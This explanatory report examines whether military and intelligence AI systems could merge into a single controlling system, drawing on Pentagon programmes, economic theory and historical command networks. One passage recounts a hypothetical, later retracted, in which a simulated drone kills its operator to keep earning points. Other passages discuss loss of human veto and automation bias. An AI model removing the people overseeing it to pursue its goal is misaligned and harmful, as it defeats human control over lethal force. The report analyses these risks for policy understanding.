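# Could Military and Intelligence AI Merge into One Controlling System?

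## What a unified controlling system would be

Armed forces and intelligence agencies own drones, satellites and surveillance networks, and increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to help run them. Most of these systems began as separate projects, and engineers are now connecting them. Whether they could become one controlling intelligence depends a good deal on what "one" means, since two systems can share as little as a map or as much as the power to order a strike.

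In this report, a unified controlling system is a single decision-maker, human or machine, that can direct sensors, weapons and vehicles across many services and agencies without an outside veto. A general would qualify if he had software that gave him this control and nobody could refuse his orders. A computer network that reached every drone in an air force would not qualify if someone outside it could block its orders.

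### Command, control and the kill chain

In the military, "command and control" has long meant that a commander holds authority over the forces assigned to a mission and directs what they do. A longer Pentagon definition, which the US standards agency NIST reprints in its glossary entry *Command and Control*, also includes the personnel, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures used to do this, so software is only one part of it.

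Colonel Frederick Coleman, who then led the US Air Force's 505th Command and Control Wing, describes command in *Command and Control Terms of Reference* (2022) as the authority to tell someone what to do, and control as the act of telling them. He adds that the people or systems that carry out control often do not hold the authority themselves. An officer who decides where to send the next pair of fighters, for example, is using authority delegated by a commander. Similarly, a program that sends orders to a thousand drones exercises control but may have no command authority.

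Australian doctrine distinguishes command from control differently. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes the doctrine's account of command, which combines a commander's responsibility, authority and accountability with the activities of decision-making and leadership. The doctrine treats control as a limited authority over part of another organisation's activities. On either account, a machine can take over sending orders much more easily than it can take over accountability for them.

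The use of force against a particular target follows a sequence that the military calls the kill chain. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into six steps:

1. Find: a sensor detects something that may be a target.
2. Fix: further sensors confirm what it is and where it is.
3. Track: sensors keep following it. If they lose it, the fix step, and perhaps the find step, starts again.
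4. Target: staff choose a weapon, check the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, estimate collateral damage and obtain approval.
5. Engage: the order goes to the operator of the weapon.
6. Assess: sensors check what the strike did.

Approval belongs to the fourth step, which can also take the longest. Staff usually spend 72 to 96 hours preparing an order that covers one day of flying against targets known in advance, but they may have only minutes when a target appears without warning. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a strike in Baghdad on 7 April 2003. There was a supposed sighting of Saddam Hussein at about 2 p.m., a B-1 bomber changed course to strike at 2:48, and its bombs had left a crater by 3 p.m. The speed of the later steps could not make up for whatever had gone wrong in the earlier ones, and Hussein survived. US soldiers captured him that December.

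People wanted to speed all this up long before today's AI. In October 1996 the Air Force's chief of staff, Ronald Fogleman, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. The slogan later grew to include "engage" and "assess", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

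### Who equips, who fights and who collects

In the United States, no single organisation runs the whole kill chain. The military departments (Army, Navy and Air Force) prepare forces and provide them to combatant commands, which use them in operations. Intelligence agencies collect and analyse much of the information that the departments and commands depend on.

The Defense Department has 11 combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a function. *Defense Primer*, a 2021 Congressional Research Service paper, describes such a command as having a single commander and significant forces from at least two military departments. According to Africa Command's *What is a Combatant Command?*, that commander can direct military activities in the assigned area regardless of which service carries them out. The commander answers to the Secretary of Defense and the President. Authority over several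 services in one place therefore already exists, but the commander of Africa Command has no authority over the Pacific or over an intelligence agency's satellites.

The intelligence community consists of 18 organisations, according to *Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. They include the National Security Agency (NSA) and the intelligence branches of the five military services, so some are also part of the Defense Department. A strike can easily involve an intelligence agency's satellite and a drone bought by the Air Force, on the orders of a combatant command.

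A new organisation may soon blur this division. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the 12th combatant command, as Peniston reported in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (2026). According to the speech, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, it would have "service-like authorities", which could mean control over people, money and purchasing as well as operations. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* lists drones, AI, and command and control systems in the command's planned portfolio.

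As planned, this command would come closer than any existing one to being a single owner of military robots, but it does not exist yet. The target date is 1 October 2027, Congress still has to approve it, and the Pentagon has not explained how it would work with the services' existing drone programmes. Myers and Tucker report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that each service would also set up its own component of the new command, which suggests that the services expect to stay involved.

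### Five levels of integration

People who argue about whether military systems are "merging" often mean different degrees of merging. The scale below separates those degrees. It was created for this report and is not taken from military doctrine.

| Level | What the organisations have in common | What each keeps for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared picture | A display of what their sensors have found | The records behind the display |
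| 2. Shared data | Records that each other's software can read | Analysis and planning |
| 3. Shared recommendations | Software that proposes actions with everyone's forces | The choice of action, and the orders |
| 4. Shared tasking | A channel that carries orders to everyone's forces | The power to approve, refuse or recall |
| 5. Single authority | One decision-maker | No power to stop an order |

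Suppose a satellite detects a mobile missile launcher on a mountain road. At level 1, the detection appears as a symbol on a map that army, navy and air staffs all have open. An analyst who wants more detail has to look in other systems and copy it across by hand. GAO found that Pentagon operations centres still relied largely on this "swivel chair" analysis, so called because the analyst turns from one screen to the next.

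At level 2, software does the copying. It matches the detection with an intercepted radio signal, last week's photographs of the same road, and the positions of friendly troops. Everyone with access can search the combined record.

At level 3, the software also recommends a strike. It might rank a drone that is 40 minutes away above a missile battery that could fire at once but would endanger a village. An officer picks one of the options, or none, and gives any order by the usual means.

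At level 4, the system that makes the recommendation also sends the instruction to the drone once the officer approves. This is a big change because separate orders now govern the two machines in the example. The U.S. Air Force tasks aircraft through an air tasking order, while most space assets have a space tasking order. Also, if an aircraft belongs to another component and the air commander has no operational or tactical control over it, that component's commander should approve any change to its tasking. A level 4 system could carry the request and reply in seconds, but that commander could still refuse.

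At level 5, the system orders the strike and nobody outside it can overrule the order, not even the service that supplied the drone, the agency that runs the satellite, or the officer who used to approve strikes.

Engineers can take a system from level 1 to level 4. Level 5 might use the same software as level 4, but it differs in who can say no, so reaching it requires somebody to give up that power or lose it.

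Autonomy in a single weapon is different from unified control. A drone with on-board autonomy can sense, decide and act without a link to a distant controller, and it may fire without human approval, but it controls only itself. Ten thousand such drones under fifty commanders would not be a unified controlling system, though they would raise serious questions about machines and killing.

The Pentagon's main effort to connect its forces is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. It dates from 2019 and concerns data and decisions across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The department added "Combined" to the name in 2023, when it brought in allies. GAO describes CJADC2 as a concept and "not itself a system", and according to the department's briefing papers, it has no single defined end-state. The early promise was to connect every sensor to every shooter, but a senior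 Air Force official told GAO that people now largely view that idea as unrealistic and unhelpful.

In October 2024 the team in charge of CJADC2 listed 12 functions that its systems should perform. They fit the first four levels of the scale fairly well. Tracking targets persistently belongs to level 1, handling data between the intelligence community and the Defense Department to level 2, generating and selecting courses of action to level 3, and directing allied commands and forces to level 4. Nothing on the list amounts to level 5, and one function does the opposite by helping to decentralise execution, with broad mission orders passed down to subordinate commanders. The list is evidence of what officials wanted in 2024, but later officials might use the same connections differently.

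Western armies have a long tradition of decentralised command. Under mission command, which NATO has adopted as its overarching command philosophy, a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and leaves subordinates to decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues note that real forces mostly mix central and local decision-making, and that armies that profess mission command differ considerably in how they apply it. A single authority over everything would conflict with this tradition, though the tradition alone could not prevent it.

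### Why one product is not one mind

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes largely from training on data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that programmers wrote. It takes an input and returns an output. A computer vision model takes an image and returns labels, such as "launcher", with their positions, and a language model takes text and returns text. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools and takes a series of actions toward a goal. It might search a database, read the result, run a calculation and then draft a message based on the results. Hepworth and colleagues call AI an umbrella term and complain that much of the debate ignores the differences between the systems it covers. They point out, for instance, that a system which only assembles a picture for a commander neither recommends nor decides anything, even if the picture influences the commander. The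 same distinction separates level 1 from level 3.

A military product can put many such parts behind one screen. The Maven Smart System, on which US forces view intelligence and choose targets, is the best-known American example. Suppose such a product contains a vision model, a route planner and a language model. The vision model reports a launcher at certain coordinates. The route planner computes a drone's path to those coordinates, but it never receives the photograph, so it cannot detect that the launcher is a plywood decoy. The language model turns both results into a paragraph for an officer. These parts share a screen and pass data from one to the next, but they need not share a memory or a goal, and an error by the first can reach the officer without any part detecting it.

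An agent with permission to run the other parts would be closer to a single controller, because one goal would govern the whole sequence. Its reach would still depend on which tools and permissions people had given it.

Much of the public debate draws on Skynet, the defence computer in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and turns on humanity. In *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, Amir Husain (2021) calls this a caricature, a single computer with a personality and a goal it set for itself. Husain founded an AI company and has an interest in calming such fears, but he is right that the picture is misleading. A system that served a handful of people would meet the definition of a unified controlling system without having a personality or a goal of its own.

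The name Skynet also causes confusion because several unrelated real programmes share it. Britain's military communications satellites have been called Skynet since 1969, fifteen years before the first Terminator film. China has a network of public surveillance cameras whose name translates as Skynet, and the NSA used the name for a programme that analysed phone records.

### Where the three views part

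One view is that military and intelligence AI systems are merging into one. Husain, for example, expects millions of sensors to feed a single AI perception system, and a form of war too fast for people to control most decisions. A second view is that secrecy, law, incompatible equipment and rivalry between organisations will keep military systems divided. A third is that control could be unified without a merger, because one person, group or AI model might direct many systems that stay separate.

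Some of this disagreement is only about which level people mean. A shared map at level 1 is not evidence that any government will reach level 5. The rest depends on matters of fact: how far the software is already joined, whether data can cross classification barriers, whether agencies can pool surveillance records, and whether one controller could keep in contact with distant satellites, drones and vehicles. It also depends on who may lawfully order the use of force, whether AI models are reliable enough to run such a system, and whether China, Russia and other states face the same limits as the United States.

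## The view that the parts are merging into one system

Some people who expect military AI to become one system are trying to make this happen. They are mostly officials, and they want commanders to stay in charge of it. Others dread it because they expect machines to end up in charge. Both groups expect it for much the same reasons, which concern speed, data, general-purpose AI and rivalry between states.

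### Officials who want integration under human command

In a memo dated 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that AI-enabled decision-making should be "the cornerstone" of CJADC2. He wanted stable funding for the Maven Smart System and "enterprise-wide integration" to give commanders the command and control they need to win wars, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026). Under this plan, the commanders are still human.

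Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, wants a "golden thread" of data that runs from sensors to a display, a decision and then action. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that he is also adding supply, readiness and budget data to Maven, a step he calls "horizontal integration". Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), submitted to Congress in May, describes Maven as a "single-pane-of-glass" for everyone from the front-line operator to the President.

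A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that a platform for sharing information is fundamentally different from a platform for command and control. Maven could change from the first into the second if staff began to carry out targeting on it instead of passing its suggestions to people for review. That change would be roughly the move from level 3 to level 4 on the scale in the previous section.

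Human command also depends on knowing which people are responsible. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directed the Maven Smart System programme. Stanley's office had recently become the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name does not mark a technical advance. The silence about Maven's director makes it harder for Congress and soldiers to find out who answers for the software, though it does not show that anyone has lost control of it.

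### Critics who expect control to slip

Michael Klare, who writes about defence for *The Nation*, fears what he calls "robot generals", automated systems that would tell American soldiers where, when and how to fight. In his *Nation* article *The Future of AI Is War*, he bases this fear on Pentagon programmes as they stood in about 2023. The Air Force was developing a network of sensors and computers that would give its forces a list of attack options. Klare expects this network to send firing instructions straight to weapons as the technology improves. The Army and Navy had comparable projects, and the Pentagon planned to link them all. A senior general had called the planned link "intertwined" with nuclear command. Klare concludes that these projects are building blocks for a "Skynet-like mega-network" that would command all US forces.

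Klare has some evidence that the links can work. In an Army test in August 2020, sensors at Yuma, Arizona, tracked simulated enemy forces, and computers in Washington state processed the data and sent fire instructions to artillery back at Yuma. The whole sequence reportedly took no more than 20 seconds. A test like this shows that computers can carry an order quickly, but not that officers have lost the power to stop it, and Klare says little about how they would lose it.

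Other writers worry that automated forces would escalate a conflict before people could intervene. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, compares this danger to the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading drove prices down by 10%. In a "flash war", opposing forces' automated systems would react to each other in the same way. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, expected military benefits from well-designed autonomous weapons but warned that their unchecked use could cause unintended escalation. It proposed automated "tripwires" to halt such escalation.

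These warnings are weak evidence that the machines will merge, because they describe interactions between systems. The flash crash came from many separate trading programs, and a flash war would need at least two opposing forces. The warnings are still good reasons to distrust fast machines that nobody supervises.

### The 2023 drone story

The best-known story of a military AI attacking its own side is false. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated test in which a drone earned points for destroying air defences. A human operator sometimes told it not to strike. *AI-controlled US military drone reportedly kills operator in test* (The Irish Times, 2023) quotes him as saying that the drone then killed the operator "because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its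 objective".

The Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation. On 2 June the society added a notice to its website saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke", according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*. Mezha.Media reports that the society explained he had described a thought experiment from outside the military. In his correction, quoted by Stratton and Kehrt, reporters for the news site The War Horse, Hamilton wrote, "We've never run that experiment," but added that the Air Force would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

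The story illustrates a real difficulty in setting goals for machines, but it is not evidence of how any drone has behaved. If a program earns points only for destroying targets, and a person's refusal to approve a strike lowers its score, removing that person raises the score. A designer could reward the program for obeying a refusal, but might overlook some other loophole. The problem here is one drone's badly chosen goal, and that drone would be just as dangerous in a force with no central controller.

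### Speed

The argument from speed runs as follows:

1. The side that acts faster wins.
2. Machines can carry out each step of the kill chain faster than people.
3. Each human step is therefore a delay that an enemy can exploit, so armed forces will remove these steps one by one.
4. In the end, machines will run the whole chain.

An article in Small Wars Journal presents the most extreme form of this view. It predicts that AI will entirely control military operations, at least in the decisive early battles, and that any country that insists on keeping humans involved will lose. The prediction depends on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle a wide range of intellectual work, as people do.

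The first premise is too simple. According to Georgia Tech, Jon Lindsay, a scholar of international relations and former naval intelligence officer, argues that success in war usually depends on the people who use the machines. The 2003 strike aimed at Saddam Hussein, for instance, was fast but missed him. Speed also leaves a force less time to notice that it has the wrong target.

The third premise is stronger than it looks, because a process can formally keep a human step while the human does less and less. At a Palantir conference, Stanley showed how Maven works. A user clicks on a detected vehicle to make it a proposed target, and the software then identifies the best weapon or vehicle for the strike. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, which includes a transcript of the talk, describes the person's remaining work as a yes or no at each stage. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*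 (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Maven and the language model Claude to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. That is about one target every 86 seconds, although many officers would have shared the work. Kane and Chaudhry warn that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates may lead operators to defer too much.

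Even if the whole argument is right, it shows that machines will run the kill chain but not how many machines there will be. A ship with a missile seconds away gains nothing by consulting a computer on another continent, so a navy that wants the fastest reaction will put the computer on the ship and let it act alone. But an air force with hundreds of aircraft and targets needs to avoid sending two aircraft to one target and none to another, which is easier for a planner that tracks them all. That planner has minutes or hours, so a 20-second delay like the one in the Yuma test would hardly matter.

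The Pentagon is preparing for both central planning and independent machines. Stanley's testimony describes national computing centres that would train the largest AI models, and portable data centres, some small enough for a backpack, that would keep working when cut off from every network. The need for speed therefore favours central planning in some tasks, and independent machines in those where seconds matter most.

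### Fusion

A second argument starts from the value of data:

1. A record becomes more useful when software can compare it with records from other sources.
2. Each new source adds a possible comparison with every source already in the network.
3. The more sources a network has, the more an outsider gains by joining, so sooner or later they all join.

Ten sources allow 45 pairwise comparisons, and twenty allow 190. Most of these are worthless, such as comparing payroll records with sonar, but a few can be very useful, such as matching a radio signal to a photograph of a launcher.

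Maven's history supports the argument better than the arithmetic does, because each connection made the next missing one more obvious. Project Maven began with software that detected cars and people in drone video. Its staff expected that giving troops this software would be enough. Then, during an exercise with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, they saw an operations centre that still ran on whiteboards and PowerPoint. Stanley said in his conference talk that the detections solved a problem for only one person in a long chain, so his team connected the rest, bringing eight or nine systems into one display. The war with Iran then showed that commanders needed to plan around the munitions they would have over the next 90 days, which gave the Pentagon a reason to connect supply data too.

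However, connecting the data and the systems was slow, and Stanley said that it took seven years. In August 2026, sources told DefenseScoop (*Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026) that the department had disclosed very little evidence that these capabilities were moving beyond "fragmented deployments". The third premise also leaves out that the whole network benefits from a secret source, but the agency that owns it bears the loss if someone exposes it.

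Fusion can also make errors more convincing. Suppose one analyst mistakes a fuel truck for a launcher and two databases copy the report. Software that does not track where reports came from may treat the copies as independent confirmation. Fusion explains why organisations would move up to level 2 or 3, but it does not explain why any of them would give up a veto.

### General AI as a translator

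Older military systems store information in different formats, and engineers have usually written special software to connect them. Language models might make much of that work unnecessary:

1. Incompatible formats are a major reason why military systems stay separate.
2. A language model can read reports, tables and code in many formats without special software for each.
3. As these models improve, connecting two systems will become cheap, and armed forces will connect far more of them.

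The Pentagon is already trying to use language models to link separate systems. Its Agent Network project aims to embed AI agents in command-and-control systems such as Maven, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). An agent could read a message from one system, look up a detail in another and fill in a request for a third, much as a staff officer does now.

The second premise requires a model to interpret terms correctly as well as use them fluently. One database might use "hostile" for a ship that staff have positively identified, while another uses it for any ship that behaves suspiciously. A model can copy the word exactly and still get its meaning wrong. Stanley credits Maven's progress partly to a shared "ontology", an agreed set of definitions for the things in the data. People had to agree on those definitions, and a model cannot settle them just by reading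 the files.

Reliability is another problem. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a test on which leading models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85% of short factual questions. These figures probably overstate the danger here, because the test is from 2025 and measures how well models recall facts, which is harder than translating a document the model has in front of it. But even a translator that got 99% of records right would corrupt 10,000 in every million. The Pentagon has also cleared eight companies, up from one, to supply advanced AI on its most highly classified networks, and their models may interpret the same record differently.

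The translator argument is the newest of the four, and it weakens an objection that used to be very strong. Incompatible software keeps systems separate less reliably than it did ten years ago. However, a model can still read only the networks that somebody has given it access to.

### Rivalry

Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. The Brennan Center reports that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, blames regulation and bureaucracy for the West's loss of deterrence against China. Palantir built Maven and profits from faster adoption.

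The underlying argument is a familiar one about arms races:

1. Each state expects its rivals to automate and connect their forces.
2. A state that holds back alone risks defeat.
3. No state can be confident that its rivals would keep a promise to hold back.
4. So every state goes ahead, even if all of them would be safer had none done so.

Hegseth uses "speed" mainly to mean how fast the armed forces learn and adopt new tools, not how fast they strike. Kane and Chaudhry doubt that being first matters most even in adoption. They argue that military competition depends more on how broadly a force can use a technology, which requires training, rules and testing. A military under pressure from rivals can remove rules faster than it produces working systems. The Pentagon, for example, set up a board that could waive department rules to speed up AI projects, then missed its July 2026 deadline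 for the first demonstrations of its priority projects.

Restraint is possible. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's AI centre in 2019, strongly favoured military AI but made an exception for nuclear command. According to Stratton and Kehrt, more than 60 countries, including the United States and China, have signed a call for responsible military use of AI. Critics say such international efforts do little to limit the weapons states can develop.

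Competition can also discourage a merger. Stanley testified that Iranian drones and missiles targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war. A single controller would be one of an enemy's main targets, so a state that expects an attack has a good reason to spread out its computers and its decisions. A race also produces at least two systems, as in the future war that Klare imagines, where American, Russian and Chinese systems each command their own country's forces.

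### Bostrom's singleton

Such rivalry would end under a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and would control the major features of its territory, such as taxation.

A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship, or a democratic world republic. Bostrom also includes a moral code that people everywhere accept and enforce. A singleton "need not be monolithic" and might contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

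A singleton is far larger than a unified controlling system as defined here. If one general controlled every American drone, satellite and missile, the United States would have a unified controlling system, but there would be no singleton while China or Russia could still threaten the country. Bostrom's idea is also useful on this smaller scale because it separates the number of decision-makers from the number of machines. A force could use five AI models and fifty networks and still have a single decision-maker at the top.

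Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the long growth of human organisation from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. He thought AI and better surveillance might help a singleton to form, while wider use of cryptography might make some kinds harder to build. The historical trend is weak evidence, since many empires have grown large and then broken up. He also gave no date, so his view is of little use for predicting what armed forces will do in the next few decades.

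He also saw benefits and risks in a singleton. It could end arms races, but if it became tyrannical or incompetent, no outside state could overtake it, intervene or take in refugees.

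## The view that military systems will stay divided

Armed forces have tried to build single command networks since the 1950s, and most of the attempts disappointed their funders. People who expect military systems to stay divided point to that history and to two explanations for it, one from the economics of decision-making and one from the way engineers work. In both explanations, organisations are more to blame than technology.

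### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, the former naval officer who doubts that speed wins wars, make the economic argument in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They argue that AI makes prediction cheaper, which raises the value of two things used with it, good data and clear judgment. Prediction here means filling in missing information from available information, so it includes identifying an object in a photograph as well as forecasting the weather. Judgment means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. Suppose a model estimates an 80% chance that a truck parked beside a clinic carries a missile launcher. Further analysis of the photograph can't settle whether that is high enough to bomb the truck, because the answer depends on what the commander values.

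Economists call two goods complements if people use them together. When bread gets cheaper, shops can sell more butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, find the same pattern in military history. Engines and long-range guns took over much of the work of moving and firing, and digital sensors later took over much of the work of watching. Each change left people with more to do at other stages, and headquarters grew. AI now does part of the interpreting, so they expect the work of deciding what matters to grow in turn. How well a machine performs depends, in their account, on the data and on the difficulty of the judgment:

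| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

A unified controlling system would have to work in all four of these conditions. War often creates the worst of them, because there are few past wars to learn from and enemies have every reason to hide, lie and change tactics. The judgments are also contested, as Lindsay (2023) points out in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, because parts of the same armed force disagree about strategy and political factions disagree about what the war is for. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to add more "veto players" (people who must agree) to each decision, because faster operations bring more units, agencies and allies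 into contact. That would move a force further from level 5, where nobody outside the system can stop an order.

The same theory also allows for central control. If a commander can state in advance exactly when to act, machines can apply that one judgment to thousands of cases. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that this gives organisations a reason to concentrate decisions at the top. In their work on the underlying economics, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb likewise find that in complex settings, how better prediction affects the importance of judgment depends greatly on whether it allows decisions to be automated. Someone with simple goals can therefore build a single controller more easily. For example, a commander who cares little about civilian deaths has fewer hard judgments to make and can more easily write the rules in advance. Similarly, Lindsay expects AI to suit censorship and internal surveillance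 in authoritarian states because data is plentiful there and the rulers agree on what they want.

In 2023 Lindsay thought that logistics, administration and intelligence analysis were more promising uses of AI than combat. Three years later, though, US forces used it to help choose targets in the war with Iran. Officers still made the decisions, at least formally, which fits the theory. But if they defer too much to the software, a tendency that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) call "automation bias", the process may lack human judgment even when that judgment is as valuable as Goldfarb and Lindsay claim.

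### Why systems copy the organisations that build them

The second, older explanation is what programmers now call Conway's law. In *How Do Committees Invent?*, Conway (1968) concluded that organisations which design systems are bound to produce designs that copy their own communication structures.

Melvin Conway argues that if two parts of a system exchange information, the people who designed them must at some point have agreed how. If those people had nothing to negotiate, the parts have no connection. The system can be drawn as dots, with a line between any two parts that exchange information, and the designers can be drawn the same way. The two drawings will match, except that a group that designed several parts will appear only once in the second.

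In Conway's military example, reprinted in Softpanorama's *Conway law*, a commander-in-chief ordered two services to develop a common weapon system, and after great effort they produced "a copy of their organization chart". Conway doesn't name the services or the weapon, so this is closer to an anecdote than to evidence. He thought military-style organisations were especially prone to the problem because each person has one superior and protocol discourages talking across the chain of command.

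Conway later recalled that the *Harvard Business Review* had rejected the paper because he had not proved his thesis. The objection had some merit, because Conway showed that a connection needs an agreement, but rival services can reach one if somebody gives them a reason. According to Softpanorama, later work at Harvard Business School did support the general tendency, finding that scattered teams tend to produce software in more separate pieces.

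Fusion is attractive because each new data source can be combined with all the others, but each connection may also need its own agreement about formats, access and security. If ten offices each own one source, connecting every pair directly may take 45 agreements.

Budgets discourage the services from connecting their systems. An officer who runs a fighter programme has to deliver that fighter on time and at the agreed price. An extra radio that helps the Navy would cost the programme money, and the benefit would show up in somebody else's results. GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) reports that the Pentagon and the services have generally put the capabilities of individual weapons ahead of connections between them. The F-22 and F-35 fighters, for instance, could not share information, partly because each came with its own communication system. The Air Force flies both aircraft, so separate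 programmes can produce incompatible systems even within one service.

The Air Force planned to get around this by putting a communications device on tanker aircraft to pass data between the fighters and command centres on the ground. It then dropped the F-22 from the device's first version, partly because the fighter would have a smaller role in the future force.

Even the Pentagon's plan to connect its systems, now called CJADC2, was divided among the services. The Air Force had its Advanced Battle Management System, the Army had Project Convergence and the Navy had Project Overmatch. In January 2023 GAO reported that the Air Force had not yet delivered any capability and that the Navy was still working on gaps of its own. Separate projects can cooperate, since the Army included Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force systems in its 2021 experiment and planned to include allies in the next one.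 These findings are nearly four years old, but in 2025 GAO still found staff copying data by hand from one screen to another.

### SAGE, a system with one job

The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, was the earliest and most successful of the big projects. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and the US Air Force feared that fast bombers could arrive before anyone had worked out their tracks. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed SAGE to speed up the defence. Radar stations sent data over dedicated telephone lines to a computer at the nearest direction centre. Operators there watched aircraft on consoles and assigned them identification numbers with a light gun, and the centre coordinated the weapons sent to intercept them. Higher-level combat centres linked the sectors into what the *SAGE Talk Transcript* calls "a centralized defense system".

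According to MITRE's *The SAGE Story*, SAGE had hundreds of radars, 24 direction centres and three combat centres when it was fully deployed in 1963, twelve years after work began, and it cost more than the Manhattan Project. I-Connect007's *Happy's Tech Talk #9* says that neither the government nor IBM, which built the computers, ever released the production costs, and that civilian estimates run from $8 billion to $12 billion. IBM gives a total of about $8 billion, including 56 computers at $30 million each. On IBM's figures, the computers cost about $1.7 billion, and roughly four-fifths of the money went on the rest of the system.

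SAGE operated for two decades, until the Air Force shut it down in 1983, though no bomber raid ever tested it. By 1963 missiles had already replaced aircraft as the main danger, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, and SAGE could not stop missiles.

SAGE's success depended on conditions that a wider system would lack. It had one task, locating bombers and working out what could reach them, and that task hardly changed from day to day. It also had something close to a single designer. Air Defense Command's *The Birth of SAGE 1951-1958* records that an early study, Project Charles, had advised putting such work under centralised management, for example at Lincoln Laboratory. Under Conway's law, one would expect that arrangement to produce a unified system. Coordination was still difficult, however. MITRE (1972) traces its founding in 1958 partly to the problems surrounding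 SAGE.

### WWMCCS, a system with every job

The World Wide Military Command and Control System, or WWMCCS, was supposed to bring warnings and intelligence to the President and the Secretary of Defense, and to let them assign missions and direct forces anywhere. In the 1960s it was a loose federation of 158 computer systems that ran 30 kinds of general-purpose software at 81 locations, according to GAO's *Problems Associated With the Worldwide Military Command and Control System* (1979). Connecting every pair of those systems directly would have required 12,403 links.

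The Pentagon responded by adopting a standard computer, which dealt with one kind of incompatibility but did not suit the commands' needs. The standard computers did batch processing, working through a queue of jobs and delivering the results later, whereas a commander in a crisis needs to ask a question, see the answer and ask another. GAO called this mismatch the principal reason for the system's data-processing problems.

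Better computers alone would not have rescued the project. In April 1979 GAO found little improvement, if any, and blamed fragmented planning and a failure to define what information commanders needed. It warned that further spending would not solve the problems without major changes. GAO's *The World Wide Military Command and Control System* (1980) recounts that in December 1979 the agency advised Congress to consider withholding the money. By 1981 auditors were examining whether each command should be free to choose its own computers, which would have reversed the attempt to standardise them.

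Organisations also failed to adopt each other's good ideas. The Air Force had been working on multilevel security, which lets people with different clearances share one computer safely. GAO's *Multilevel Computer Security Requirements* (1978) found that WWMCCS officials had neither endorsed nor supported this work, although they had the problem it was meant to solve. The Pentagon finally replaced WWMCCS in 1996.

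### OGAS and the Soviet ministries

The Soviet Union is the best test of whether a dictatorship can connect its systems more easily because its leaders can order everyone to join, although the Soviet project was civilian. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, proposed a network that would link computers at large factories and government agencies to manage the whole economy. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, did not support it. In 1962 the mathematician Viktor Glushkov began work on a similar plan, later known as OGAS, the Russian initials for a national automated system for processing information.

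Glushkov's design resembled the state it was meant to serve. It had a main centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and as many as 20,000 local terminals, all connected by telephone lines. A review in Times Higher Education, *How Not to Network a Nation*, calls the infrastructure "complex, multi-tiered and rigidly directed", almost the opposite of the flexible networks then being developed in the West. The leadership refused to fund it in 1970. A Communist Party congress the next year backed only the expansion of local information systems.

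*InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) follows these proposals as officials debated and revised them. The historian Benjamin Peters attributes the failure largely to conflicting institutional interests. In *An Interview with Benjamin Peters* (ASEEES), he adds that the reformers struggled to account for the informal dealings by which the economy actually ran. A ministry that controlled its own figures could use them to bargain over targets and budgets. OGAS, the proposed national network, needed the ministries' cooperation, but it would have reduced their power by letting outsiders check those figures.

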